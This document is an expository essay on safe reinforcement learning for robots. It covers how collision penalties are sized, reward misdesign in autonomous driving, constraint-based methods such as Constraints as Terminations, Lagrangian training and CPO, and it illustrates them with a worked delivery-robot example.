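The gap can be much wider when the task reward already favours the safe route. Suppose p is 0 and the final step to the goal earns +10. The rewards now range from −1 to 10, and the Minmax penalty rises to 22. But the robot earns 9 points by going to the goal and loses 1 by entering the unsafe state, so it needs no extra penalty.

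The mistake is in the proof of the second part, which replaces a term that is zero or negative with the positive quantity (Rₘₐₓ − Rₘᵢₙ) × D. Nangue Tasse and colleagues also report a result that conflicts with their claim. When p was close to 0.5, a penalty calculated from C alone, which is half the Minmax penalty there, still produced safe policies. They described this as perhaps unexpected.

A revised version of *ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2024) changes the earlier claim. It defines the Minmax penalty as the smallest penalty that leads to safe optimal policies regardless of the task rewards, and gives a lower and an upper bound for it instead of an exact formula. It also proves that estimating the penalty accurately is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently for every large problem.

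The formula can give a much larger penalty than necessary. Suppose a collision ended the delivery robot's trip halfway, as the theory requires. The diameter is about 8 steps and the rewards range from −1 to 99. The two choices that differ least in safety are the long route and staying at the dock, so C is only 0.005. The formula then gives a penalty of about 160,000, nearly nine times what is needed to keep the robot at the dock. The robot would stay there, because staying is the only policy that minimises the chance of a collision.

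If the engineers removed the option of staying, C would be 0.095 and the formula would give about 8,400. The robot would take the long route, but it does that without any penalty when collisions end its trips.

### Learning the penalty during training

A robot can't easily measure C or D, because both depend on every possible policy. Nangue Tasse and colleagues therefore use a simpler rule. The robot records the lowest and highest rewards it has received and the lowest and highest value estimates it has made for any state. When the robot enters an unsafe state, the algorithm replaces the reward with the lowest value estimate minus the highest. This difference replaces (Rₘᵢₙ − Rₘₐₓ) × D in the formula, and C is treated as 1.

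For the delivery robot, the highest value is 99, one step from the door. If the lowest is −1, the penalty is 100. This is well above 42 and well below 18,400, so the robot would take the long route and keep delivering. The simpler rule gives a more useful result than the theorem, but only because it leaves out how little the robot can reduce its risk by switching from the long route to the dock.

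Ignoring C makes the starting penalty too small when harm is rare. If each route had a hundredth as many collisions, the penalty would have to exceed about 4,000, but the rule would still start with 100. Nangue Tasse and colleagues note that in a random environment the penalty grows slowly with each accident, because accidents lower the value estimates. But the robot in that building would have to hit people before the penalty was large enough to keep it off the more dangerous route.

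They first tested the rule on a small grid in which a robot had to reach a goal and avoid lava. The robot gained 1 point for reaching the goal and lost 0.1 for each step. In the main version, a random action replaced the robot's choice 25% of the time. They averaged the results over 70 runs and compared the learned penalty with fixed penalties between 0 and 5. The robot often ended up in the lava when the penalty was small and took longer to learn when it was large. The learned penalty balanced safety and learning speed well. When they varied the share of random actions from 0 to 50%, the learned penalty was larger in the more random versions. The robot also fell into the lava more often in those versions, which was unavoidable because it started next to the lava.

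A harder test used Safety Gym, a set of simulated navigation tasks from OpenAI. A simple robot with distance sensors had to reach a series of goals among obstacles. The researchers changed the task so that hitting a hazard ended the episode with a reward of −1. They added their rule to TRPO, a standard learning algorithm, and compared this version with ordinary TRPO, TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO. The last two try to keep a separate cost below a limit. The researchers set that limit to zero, which worked best for those algorithms, and ran each method 10 times.

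With each of the three established algorithms, the robot earned high returns but kept hitting hazards fairly often. The learned penalty greatly reduced the failure rate. The robot still learned to reach its goals, but its returns were lower, partly because the task reward favoured moving directly towards the goals and the safer paths were less direct.

This is good evidence that a penalty can work better than a constraint in a complex task, but weaker evidence for this particular way of choosing the penalty. Ordinary TRPO received only −1 for hitting a hazard, and the study didn't test a larger fixed penalty, such as 10 or 50. A penalty chosen by hand might have done just as well, as fixed penalties of a suitable size did on the lava grid.

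In a simpler task with one large obstacle, the researchers again replaced 0, 25 or 50% of the robot's actions with random ones. Over 5 runs, the percentage replaced made little difference to the robot's failure rate or returns. A single obstacle leaves plenty of room to go around it, so the robot could probably stay far enough away for random movements not to matter.

Nangue Tasse and colleagues acknowledge that their method makes robots very cautious and treats all unsafe states as equally bad. They note that "breaking a vase" is less unsafe than "hitting a baby", and suggest multiplying the penalty by a different weight for each harm. The robot might then pass close to a vase but keep well away from a child. Somebody would still have to choose the weights, which brings back part of the problem the method was meant to solve.

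The most recent version, *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* (Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues, 2026), concentrates on the practical rule. The penalty is the difference between the highest and lowest values the robot has estimated, and engineers can add it to any reinforcement learning algorithm without choosing new settings.

The rule worked less well when unsafe states didn't end the episode. In the original Safety Gym task, the robot can drive through a hazard and continue, and every episode lasts 1,000 steps. In the 2023 experiments, the robot received the learned penalty on each step it spent in a hazard. It accumulated less cost during training than it did with the established algorithms, but it struggled to earn reward while avoiding hazards. The delivery robot also continues after a collision, so its engineers would have to end the trip when one happens for the theory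 to apply.

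## What goes wrong with penalties during training

An engineer who knew every collision rate before training could calculate a suitable penalty from the thresholds in the previous section. Most engineers don't know these rates, so they choose a number that looks reasonable and see how the robot behaves. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) examined how well researchers had chosen such numbers for self-driving cars.

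One review collected 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving and studied 10 of them in detail. This took a lot of correspondence with the researchers who wrote them, because only one of the 10 fully described its reward, discount factor, time step and conditions for ending an episode.

### Rewards that score a crash above staying parked

Knox and colleagues first compared a car that drives normally until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. They assumed that people would rather leave a car parked than send it to a certain collision, so a sound reward function should give the parked car the higher return. They could calculate both returns for 9 of the 10 reward functions, and 7 of those gave the crash the higher return.

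A reward function that fails this test can still train a careful driver, because a drive that ends safely normally scores higher than one that ends in a crash. The error matters when the car can't drive safely, as in a snowstorm, and has to choose between taking the risk and not driving.

The second test measures how much risk a reward function tolerates. It looks for the crash rate at which driving and staying parked have the same average return, called the indifference point. If p is the share of drives that succeed, then at this point

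p × return for success + (1 − p) × return for a crash = return for staying parked

Suppose a successful 1-kilometre drive earns 10 points, a crash halfway earns −5 and staying parked earns 0. A car that crashed on two drives out of three would average 0, the same as a parked car. Over three drives it would cover 2 kilometres and crash twice, so the indifference point is one collision per kilometre. A car that crashed less often would score higher than a parked one. If a crash earned −1,000 instead, the indifference point would be about one collision per 100 kilometres.

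Knox and colleagues compared the results with the crash rates of American drivers, including a rough estimate for drunk 16–17-year-olds. Under all 9 reward functions, a car that crashed more often than the drunk teenagers could still score higher than a parked car. Under the most cautious of the 9, even a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as the teenagers could do so. The indifference distance grows roughly in proportion to the crash penalty, so the researchers who designed that function would have had to make its penalty about 2,000 times as large just to rule out cars that crash more often than the drunk teenagers.

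One of the 9 reward functions came from work on a racing video game, and Knox and colleagues say that real-world safety standards shouldn't apply to it. The other 8 still don't meet those standards. The figures for human drivers include only collisions reported to the police, so the comparison is slightly unfair to the cars, but unreported minor collisions are unlikely to account for a factor of 2,000.

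The same test reveals a weakness in the delivery robot's penalty. Penalties of 100 and 10,000 both lead the robot to take the long route. With a penalty of 100, that route scores higher than staying at the dock as long as the robot hits somebody on fewer than 92% of trips. With a penalty of 10,000, it scores higher only if the robot hits somebody on fewer than 0.92% of trips. If the building became so crowded that the robot hit somebody on 20% of trips by either route, a robot retrained with the smaller penalty would keep delivering.

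*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) turns such comparisons into a metric of how well a reward function agrees with a person's preferences between patterns of behaviour. The metric is unreliable if people's stated preferences don't reflect what they believe.

Collision penalties have since become standard in simulated driving. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) covers about 100 papers that used the driving simulator CARLA and lists 72 with a collision term in the reward. Even when a reward includes a collision penalty, the penalty can be far too small.

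Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a hand-picked collision penalty is hard to interpret, because its effect depends on the size of every other reward. Many reward functions also give the same penalty for a gentle bump as for hitting a pedestrian at speed. One alternative in their review multiplies the penalty by (speed² + 0.5), so a collision at a speed of 10 is penalised 67 times as heavily as one at a speed of 1.

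### Tuning by trial and error

Researchers told Knox and colleagues how they had designed the rewards in 8 of the publications. In all 8 cases, they had started with a weighted sum of terms, trained a car, and adjusted the weights or the terms until they were satisfied. This process catches obvious mistakes. Knox and colleagues found no catastrophic loopholes in the driving literature, and suspect that the researchers had already removed them by tuning.

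But a penalty tuned with one set-up may not work with another. Suppose the delivery robot's engineers try a penalty of 100 without discounting, see the robot take the long route, and keep that penalty. Later they set the discount factor to 0.9 because it makes training more stable. The short route now returns about 69 before penalties and the long route about 42, so the gap has grown from 4 points to 27. If collisions happen halfway, the penalty has to exceed about 316 to keep the robot on the long route, so with a penalty of 100 it goes back to the short one.

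*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) measured how common this kind of overfitting is. The researchers used a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent has 200 steps and must spend as many of them as possible not hungry, but it can't eat while it is thirsty, and it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step. The reward depends only on whether the agent is hungry and whether it is thirsty, so four numbers define each reward function. The researchers generated 5,196 of these functions and trained 10 agents with each, under several discount factors and learning rates.

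They then ranked the reward functions by how long the agents were free of hunger, and compared the rankings using a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The rankings at discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8 had a correlation of 0.07. No change of discount factor or learning rate gave a correlation above 0.12. With one reward function, the agents were free of hunger for about 94,000 of the 400,000 training steps at a discount factor of 0.8, but only about 13,000 at 0.99. Changing the learning algorithm had a similar effect. In a smaller test with 107 reward functions, the correlations between pairs of algorithms ranged from −0.08 to 0.25.

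Booth and colleagues also gave 30 people trained in reinforcement learning an hour to design a reward for this task. Of the 30 final reward functions, 25 led to the right behaviour when the food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 did when they were in opposite corners. The other 16 failed to describe the task, even though the grid was tiny and the participants could have used the true measure of success as the reward.

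The most common cause was that the experts rated how good each situation was without considering how the ratings would add up. One of them gave 1 point for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. With these rewards, the best policy is to stay at the water and drink for ever, collecting 0.3 a step, even though each number looks sensible on its own. Engineers can misjudge a safety penalty in the same way. A 20-point penalty for a collision is too small to change the delivery robot's route, although it looks severe beside the 1 point lost for each step.

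Of the 22 participants who tried several reward functions and submitted one that worked in the easy layout, 15 (68%) had overfitted. Booth and colleagues counted a reward as overfitted if an earlier one by the same person did much better with any of three standard algorithms. This definition is broad, since participants only had to make their reward work with the algorithm they chose. The study also used a single task with no safety penalties, and most participants were students. Its finding that many experts failed to describe the task is stronger, because it doesn't depend on the definition of overfitting.

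Engineers can reduce the problem by having fewer weights to tune. In *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023) trained several kinds of legged robot to cross difficult terrain. They expressed much of what they wanted as constraints and had to tune only one reward coefficient.

### Robots that stop trying

A penalty that suits a trained robot can be far too large for a beginner. Suppose the delivery robot hasn't yet learned to steer around people, and hits somebody on half its trips by either route. The average returns are then

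short route: 96 − 0.5c

long route: 92 − 0.5c

stay at the dock: 0

Once c exceeds 192, staying at the dock is best for the beginner. A penalty of 1,000 would send a skilled robot down the long route, but it gives the beginner −404 points on the short route and −408 on the long one, so the algorithm correctly learns to keep the robot at the dock. The robot then gets very little practice at steering around people and doesn't become skilled enough to score better by driving than by staying. Exploration still sends it out occasionally, but most of those trips lose points, which reinforces staying at the dock.

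Knox and colleagues discuss the objection that a collision penalty high enough for the real world might stop a car from ever learning to drive, so researchers may have good reason to use a lenient one. They reply that engineers can start training from a policy that already drives fairly well, or use a carefully designed shaping reward. The task reward should reflect how much risk people accept, which doesn't change with the robot's skill.

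*Trajectory First*, the study in which increased collision penalties stopped a simulated robot from touching a button, also shows one way to prevent freezing. The button was set in a box, and the robot lost points for touching any other part of the box. Under the increased penalties, the existing method's returns fell close to zero. Another method, which explored by adding random noise to the neural network's parameters, froze in much the same way even under the original penalties. The noise made the arm hit the box so often that most of the method's policies avoided contact.

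*Trajectory First* addressed this by searching, before training any policy, for complete movements that pressed the button. The best of these movements then supplied half of the data in each training batch. Under the increased penalties, this method's returns fell too, but all its policies still pressed the button. Pressing the button was therefore still worthwhile under the penalties, and the existing method had failed to discover how to do it. This result supports the suggestion to start from a good policy, although it comes from one simulated task with five training runs.

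### Harms too rare to learn from

The opposite problem occurs when the robot rarely receives the penalty. If it hits somebody on one trip in 20,000, it has about a 61% chance of completing 10,000 training trips without a collision. Without a collision, the robot learns the same behaviour whether the penalty is a million or zero.

The robot may overreact to a rare collision. Suppose the penalty is 1,000 and the robot has learned that the long route is worth 92. If it then hits somebody, the trip returns −908. If the robot moves its estimate halfway towards each new return, as in the first section, the estimate drops to −408. Staying at the dock now looks better, even though the long route is worth 87 on average. Moving the estimate only 1% of the way would lower it to 82, so the robot would keep delivering. But it would need many more trips, and probably more collisions, to learn that a route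 is dangerous.

Near misses are more common than collisions, so penalising them gives the robot more to learn from. Abouelazm and colleagues recommend combining a collision penalty with a continuous measure of risk, such as the time to collision, which is how long the vehicle would take to hit something if nothing changed. A second penalty applies when this time falls below a threshold. Engineers then have to choose a weight for this penalty too, and if they set it too high, a delivery robot might stay out of a busy corridor.

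### Raising the penalty gradually

To remedy freezing, Knox and colleagues propose starting with a small collision penalty and raising it to its proper value as the robot improves. The table shows how this might work for the delivery robot, assuming that its collision rate is the same on both routes and that it takes the short route.

| Trips with a collision | Gradually raised penalty | Average return | Average return with a penalty of 10,000 from the start |
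|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 46 | −4,904 |
| 5% | 1,000 | 46 | −404 |
| 0.5% | 10,000 | 46 | 46 |

If the full penalty applies from the start, driving scores higher than staying at the dock only after the robot has learned to drive well, so training discourages the practice it needs. Raising the penalty gradually keeps the score for driving above the score for staying at the dock throughout training, so the robot keeps practising.

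The lenient stage is a form of shaping that changes the best policy until the penalty reaches its proper value. The robot learns its first habits while collisions are only lightly penalised, so this stage belongs in a simulator. Engineers have to judge when to raise the penalty, because the robot will freeze if they raise it too early.

### When ending the episode becomes a reward

Many training programs end an episode when the robot falls or crashes. This penalises the robot if it would otherwise have earned more reward, but spares it further losses if it would otherwise have kept losing reward.

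A walking robot might make 50 decisions a second in episodes of 10 seconds. While it is still clumsy, it might earn 0.4 points per decision for moving and lose 1 point per decision for effort and jerky motion. A full episode of 500 decisions then returns −300, but falling over after 10 decisions ends the episode with a return of −6. Unless the engineers add a penalty of more than 294 points for falling, the robot scores higher by falling early.

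Per-step penalties can also make a collision worthwhile when it doesn't end the episode. Abouelazm and colleagues describe how a car stuck behind an obstacle might crash into it because the penalties for waiting add up to more than the collision penalty. The delivery robot loses 1 point per step, so with a collision penalty of 50, it would score higher by driving into somebody than by waiting 60 steps for them to move.

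Some engineers prevent this by keeping every reward at zero or above. *SoloParkour* (2024), a paper on training legged robots to cross obstacles, adds a bonus of 0.5 for each step the robot survives, then replaces any negative total with zero. The clumsy walker's −0.6 per step would become −0.1 and then 0, so it would no longer gain anything by falling early.

Clipping, which replaces negative totals with zero, can erase penalties. The clumsy walker would receive 0 whether its penalties came to 1 point or 10, so moving a little more smoothly would not raise its reward unless its penalties fell below 0.9.

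Clipping negative rewards to 0 would remove the delivery robot's penalty for hitting somebody. An ordinary step earns −1, and a step with a collision and a penalty of 1,000 earns −1,001, but both would become 0. If the engineers first added a bonus of 2 per step, an ordinary step would earn 1 and a collision would still earn 0 after clipping. The penalty would then be worth 1 point instead of 1,000, and the robot would gain a point for each extra step it took before making its delivery. *SoloParkour* avoids most of this danger because it enforces limits on its robot's behaviour separately from the clipped reward.

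### Constraints as Terminations

The method that *SoloParkour* uses for this is Constraints as Terminations. Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024), in *CaT*, developed it for a small four-legged robot called Solo-12. Whenever the robot breaks a limit, the learning algorithm treats the episode as if it might have ended there, with a probability δ that depends on how badly the robot broke the limit:

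δ = highest allowed probability × (size of the violation / largest recent violation)

If the robot breaks several limits at once, the algorithm uses only the largest δ. It multiplies the reward for that step and all later rewards by 1 − δ. The simulation continues, so the robot can also learn how to get back within the limits.

For example, the torque limit for Solo-12's motors is 3 newton-metres. Suppose a motor applies 3.5, the largest recent excess was 1, and the highest allowed probability is 25%. Then δ is 0.125. If the robot receives 1 point per step and the discount factor is 0.99, its discounted future rewards total 100 points while it stays within the limits. A single violation of this size reduces this total by 12.5 points, and repeating it on every step reduces the total to about 6.5.

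Chane-Sane and colleagues set the highest probability to 100% for a few limits, such as those on knee collisions and the force at the feet. For the others, they raised it from 5% to 25% during training, which works like the gradually raised penalty. In simulation, they compared the method with two stricter versions and with their own adaptation of Zhang and colleagues' exact-penalty method.

| Method | Average total reward | Time spent above the torque limit |
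|---|---|---|
| 100% probability for every limit, scaled by the size of the violation | 0 | – |
| Any violation ends all future reward | 0 | – |
| Adapted exact-penalty method | 593 | 8% |
| Constraints as Terminations | 683 | 0.5% |

The stricter versions learned nothing. Chane-Sane and colleagues suggest that an untrained robot always breaks at least one of its 60-plus limits, so it never receives a reward to learn from. The comparison shows that the limits have to be softer at first, but not whether tightening them gradually matters, because the successful version also had a much lower maximum strictness.

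The robot made 40 attempts at each obstacle on a real obstacle course. On average, it succeeded on 79.4% of attempts and spent 0.5% of the time above the torque limit. It did worst on stairs that it had to climb sideways, where it succeeded on only 42.5% of attempts and often did not step onto them. In another version, the researchers also treated the instruction to move at a given speed as a limit, so the robot lost reward by standing still. This version climbed the sideways stairs on 85% of attempts, but its time above the torque limit there rose from 0.3% to 1.8%. Even with soft limits, a robot can learn to avoid a difficult task, and training it to attempt the task can lead to more violations.

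### Why the rewards must not be negative

Multiplying rewards by 1 − δ discourages violations only if the rewards are positive. Suppose a robot earns 0.5 points for its task on one step and loses 0.8 for using too much power, for a total of −0.3. If it also breaks a limit and δ is 0.25, the total becomes −0.225, so breaking the limit increases its reward. If δ is 1, the total becomes 0 and the power penalty disappears.

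Chane-Sane and colleagues assumed non-negative rewards and noted that engineers can treat any reward with a lower bound in the same way. Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations*, examined what happens if engineers add ordinary penalties anyway. They point out that the penalties shrink when the robot exceeds its limits. A robot that exceeds its torque or speed limits usually also uses more power, so the power penalty gets weaker just as the robot starts to use too much.

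They therefore replaced each penalty with a reward for the opposite behaviour. Instead of subtracting points for power, for example, they added a multiple of

exp(−power / typical power)

which is 1 when the robot uses no power and falls towards 0 as it uses more. Every term in the reward is then zero or positive, so breaking a limit can only reduce the robot's return. This doesn't solve every part of the problem. When δ is 1, the robot receives nothing for that step however much power it uses, just as it would with a penalty.

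Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues used this reward to train a simulated four-legged robot with an arm to reach target positions on the Moon. They raised the highest probability for soft limits from 5% to 25% over the first 60% of training, to keep the robot from settling too early on very cautious behaviour. Under nominal conditions, the arm ended an average of 3.22 centimetres from its target. The robot spent as little as a tenth as much time breaking soft limits as one trained without them, and it never broke a hard limit. The experiments tested the effect of the limits but not of replacing penalties with positive rewards, so the argument for doing so is mainly algebraic.

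They also warn that soft limits aren't guarantees, because a robot will accept some violations if it gains enough reward from them. They say hard limits, which have a termination probability of 100%, leave no such trade-off. But a trade-off remains when harm depends on chance. If a collision ended all the delivery robot's future rewards, the robot would lose about 98 points by hitting somebody halfway along the short route. That is enough to make it take the long route when the short one has collisions on 10% of trips. If both routes had a hundredth as many collisions, the short route would return about 95.9 on average and the long one about 92, so the robot would take the short route again. The engineers couldn't prevent this by raising the termination probability, because it is already 100% and the robot can't lose more than the reward it still has to gain.

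## Training with limits on harm instead of penalties

The delivery robot's engineers could set a limit on collisions, such as 1 in every 100 trips, instead of choosing a penalty. They would then let the algorithm find the fastest way to deliver parcels within that limit.

This turns the problem into a constrained MDP. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, allow one or more cost functions, with a limit for each. They calculate a policy's expected cost in the same way as its expected return, by adding up discounted costs instead of discounted rewards. The problem is then to

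maximise expected return, subject to expected cost i ≤ limit i, for every cost i

Each harm can have its own limit, so engineers don't have to decide how many broken vases are as bad as one bruised ankle. But discounting makes later collisions count for less. If γ = 0.9, a collision halfway along the short route counts as 0.81 of a collision, and one halfway along the long route counts as 0.66. A limit on the discounted total therefore doesn't exactly limit the number of people hit. There is no discounting in the delivery examples below.

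### The best policy under a limit

With a limit of 1 collision per 100 trips, the robot can't always take the short route, which has collisions on 10% of trips. The long route has them on only 0.5%, so a robot that always took it would leave half of its allowance unused. It can earn slightly more by mixing the two. If it takes the short route on a fraction x of its trips, the number of collisions per trip is

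0.005 + 0.095x

This reaches 0.01 when x is 1/19, or about 5.3%. The robot's average return is then 92.2, compared with 92 for the long route alone.

No fixed penalty reliably produces this policy. With a penalty below the threshold of about 42, the robot always takes the short route, and with a higher one it never does. At the threshold, both routes and every mixture of them return about 91.8, so the reward doesn't favour 1 trip in 19 over any other proportion. The threshold is also the same for every limit between 0.5% and 10%, so engineers can't use the penalty to specify which limit they chose.

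*Safe Value Functions*, which proved that a large enough penalty works when the robot can avoid all risk, also shows that this result doesn't extend to limits above zero. In its example, a robot can stay where it is and earn nothing, or enter a failure state and earn 1 point. The discount factor is 0.1 and the limit on discounted risk is 0.01. If the robot chooses failure with probability θ, its return and its risk both come to 0.1θ, so the best permitted value of θ is 0.1. With a penalty of p, the robot instead maximises

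0.1θ × (1 − 0.1p)

If the penalty p is below 10, the robot scores best by always failing, and if p is above 10, it scores best by staying put. When p is exactly 10, the expression is zero for every θ, so a robot that always fails scores as well as one that respects the limit.

Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give an example that doesn't involve failures. A robot must spend at least a third of its time in each of two rooms and as much of the rest as possible in a hall between them. At each step, it can stay in a room or return to the hall, but from the hall it must enter one of the rooms. If it picks randomly between its two options, with equal probability at every step, it spends exactly a third of its time in each place, which is the best it can do.

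Suppose the engineers give 1 point for each step in the hall and choose how many points to give for each step in each room. If both rooms are worth less than 1 point, the robot never stays in a room for a second step, so it spends half its time in the hall and can't spend a third in each room. If one room is worth more than 1 point and more than the other room, the robot stays there forever. If both are worth exactly 1 point, every policy earns the same. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues explain that an ordinary MDP always has a best policy that makes no random choices, but the best policy for a constrained MDP often has to choose at random.

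### The reward hypothesis

According to Richard Sutton's long-debated reward hypothesis, any goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single reward signal. The delivery robot's limit and the two rooms both seem to be counterexamples.

A defender of the hypothesis can reply that it is odd to want the delivery robot to mix the short and long routes. The robot takes the short route on 100 of its 1,900 trips. This saves 400 steps and causes 9.5 more collisions than the long route would, or one extra collision for every 42 steps saved. If saving 42 steps is worth an extra collision, the robot should take the short route on every trip, and otherwise it should never take it.

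This reply relies on a principle that decision theorists call independence. Somebody who prefers A to B should also prefer a 1-in-19 chance of A to a 1-in-19 chance of B, if the outcome is otherwise the same. Engineers who set a 1% limit violate this principle. They prefer the long route to the short one if the robot must always take the same route, but they prefer a 1-in-19 chance of the short route, with the long route otherwise, to always taking the long route. In 2023 Bowling and colleagues worked out the conditions under which the reward hypothesis holds (*Settling the Reward Hypothesis*), and independence is one of them. Defenders of the hypothesis can therefore accept that no reward expresses the 1% limit but deny that the limit expresses a sensible goal.

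I find this reply persuasive for the delivery robot but less persuasive for the two rooms. Someone can consistently want both rooms watched, because a visit to a neglected room is worth more than another minute in the room the robot has just watched.

The usual answer to that case is to give the robot a memory, because a reward that depends only on its present position can't reflect which room it has neglected. If the state also records recent visits, the robot can follow a fixed cycle of hall, first room, first room, hall, second room, second room. This gives each place exactly a third of the time, and a reward for keeping to the cycle makes it the best policy. A delivery robot with a trip counter could likewise take the short route on every nineteenth trip. But the engineers would have to solve the constrained problem themselves to find the right schedule before they could reward it.

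Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2023), in *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties*, use memory more generally. They add the cost so far in the episode to the state, and penalise the robot only if the total exceeds an allowance. They prove that an infinite penalty gives the best policy among those that never exceed the allowance, and that a large enough finite penalty keeps the probability of exceeding it below any chosen level. For the delivery robot, suppose a single collision exceeds the allowance and the engineers will accept one on at most 1% of trips. With the penalty of about 9,600 that the formula gives, the robot takes the long route every time. This meets the limit but earns less than the best mixture of routes would. For limits on average cost, Jiang and colleagues likewise guarantee only that the policy meets the limit, not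 that it is the best one that does.

### Lagrangian training

The most common way to train a robot under a limit is to let the algorithm adjust the penalty. The adjustable penalty, λ, is a Lagrange multiplier. Training repeats three steps:

1. Update the policy to earn more of (reward − λ × cost).
2. Run the policy and measure its average cost.
3. Replace λ with λ + η × (average cost − limit), or with 0 if the result is negative.

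The step size η sets how fast λ changes. The penalty rises while the robot is over the limit and falls while it is under.

Suppose the delivery robot's engineers start λ at 0 and set η to 100, and the robot fully learns the best route for the current penalty in each round.

| Round | λ | Route | Trips with a collision | Change in λ per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 0, 9, 18, 27, 36 | Short | 10% | +9 |
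| 6–11 | 45 falling to 42.5 | Long | 0.5% | −0.5 |
| 12 | 42 | Short | 10% | +9 |
| 13–30 | 51 falling to 42.5 | Long | 0.5% | −0.5 |
| 31 | 42 | Short | 10% | +9 |

From round 12 onwards, the robot takes the short route in one round in every 19, so its average collision rate is exactly 1%. But no single round produces a policy with that rate. If engineers stopped training after round 30, they would deploy a robot that always takes the long route, but one more round of training would give them a robot that hits somebody on 10% of trips.

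Calvo-Fullana and colleagues found the same switching in the problem with two rooms, and conclude that engineers can't, in general, stop such an algorithm and assume that its current policy is close to the best. They instead train one policy that takes λ as an input, and keep updating λ after deployment. The multiplier then records how far the robot has fallen short of its requirements. They prove that the long-run averages meet every limit, with a return close to the best possible. In a simulated test, the robot had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four respective regions, and it met these requirements in all 100 runs.

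A guarantee that covers only the long-run average is weak when the harm is a collision. The procedure starts λ at 0 on deployment, so the delivery robot would take the short route until it had hit enough people to raise λ above 42. If each round lasted 1,000 trips, there would be about 500 collisions before then. The engineers could start λ higher, but only if they already had some idea of the right penalty.

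### How well adjusted penalties work

Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018), in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, developed RCPO, a widely used version of Lagrangian training. It updates the robot's value estimates fastest, the policy more slowly and λ slowest, so that each part has nearly settled before the next one changes much. They prove that this process ends with a policy that meets the limit, provided that every policy that breaks the limit can be made safer by some small change.

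"Reward Constrained Policy Optimization" tests its method, RCPO, on six simulated robots that had to move forward while keeping average motor torque below 25%. The table gives torque and reward for three of the robots.

| Method | Half-cheetah | Ant | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 37.8%, 2,990 | 36.7%, 1,313 | 24.6%, 3,364 |
| Fixed penalty of 0.1 | 13.9%, −0.4 | 16.6%, 1,012 | 13.6%, 824 |
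| RCPO | 26.7%, 1,547 | 15.2%, 1,032 | 25.2%, 592 |

A fixed penalty of 0.1 reduced the ant's reward by less than a quarter but left the half-cheetah with none. RCPO's main attraction is that it found a workable penalty for both robots without tuning by hand. However, it finished slightly over the limit on three of the six robots, and it did worse on the walker. Without any penalty, the walker already used slightly less torque than the limit allowed and earned nearly six times as much reward as it did with RCPO.

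The reproduction of the half-cheetah experiment in ICLR Blogposts' *Adaptive Reward Penalty in Safe Reinforcement Learning* shows that fixed penalties transfer poorly, even when the task is the same and only details of the training program differ. A penalty of 1.0, ten times the one that had stopped the original robot, left the new robot earning about 1,500 with an average torque of 39%. With the adjusted penalty, the new robot walked within the limit, although the researchers had to raise λ faster than the theory allows.

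Adjusted penalties also respond late. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty*, point out that λ can't jump to the right value when the robot breaks a limit, and that a robot approaching the limit gets no warning. Once λ has grown, it takes time to shrink, so the robot may then be too cautious. Some algorithms reduce these swings by also responding to the size of the current violation and how fast the cost is changing.

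The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a policy may break its limits while the multiplier is still adapting. In the table above, the delivery robot does so in each of its first five rounds. Such violations matter less in a simulator, but they make the method a poor choice for a robot that learns among people.

A limit on average harm also does not account for how the harm is distributed across trips. A robot that hits one person on 1% of trips has the same average as a robot that hits ten people on 0.1% of trips. Engineers who want to rule out the second robot need a different limit, such as one on the probability of a very harmful trip.

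### Constrained Policy Optimization

Achiam and colleagues designed Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) to keep the robot within its limits, or close to them, throughout training. After each batch of episodes, the algorithm estimates how small changes to the policy would affect return and cost. It then looks for the change with the largest predicted gain in return that keeps the predicted cost within the limit and the new policy's action probabilities within a distance δ of the old ones. The distance is limited because the predictions are reliable only for small changes.

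If no change that small would bring the cost within the limit, CPO reduces the cost as fast as it can, regardless of the reward. It calculates a new multiplier for every update, so there is no delay while an old one adjusts. For the delivery robot, CPO could in principle reach the best mixture, because it would stop increasing the share of short trips when the predicted collision rate reached 1%.

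The predictions can be wrong, so Achiam and colleagues prove a bound on the expected cost after an update:

expected cost ≤ limit + √(2δ) × γε/(1 − γ)²

Here ε is the most that the new policy's choice of action changes the expected future cost in any state. The bound is very loose. If δ is 0.01 and γ is 0.99, the last term is about 1,400ε. If a robot's cost is at most 1 per step, its discounted total can't exceed 100, so the bound is higher than any possible total once ε is above about 0.07. The experiments are better evidence that the method works.

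In one task, simulated robots earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a narrower safe area. In another, they had to collect apples and avoid bombs. CPO kept the amount of unsafe behaviour close to the limit in every test. A Lagrangian method usually met the limit by the end but exceeded it earlier in training. With a four-legged robot, for example, the amount of unsafe behaviour stayed roughly within the limit until the robot learned to run, then jumped. Starting the method's penalty multiplier at 1,000 kept the simplest robot within its limit but could greatly reduce the reward it earned.

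Achiam and colleagues also tried fixed penalties on the four-legged robot. With a penalty of 1, it committed a huge number of safety violations, and with a penalty of 5, it never learned to earn any reward. A penalty between the two might work, but engineers would have to search for it again for every robot and task.

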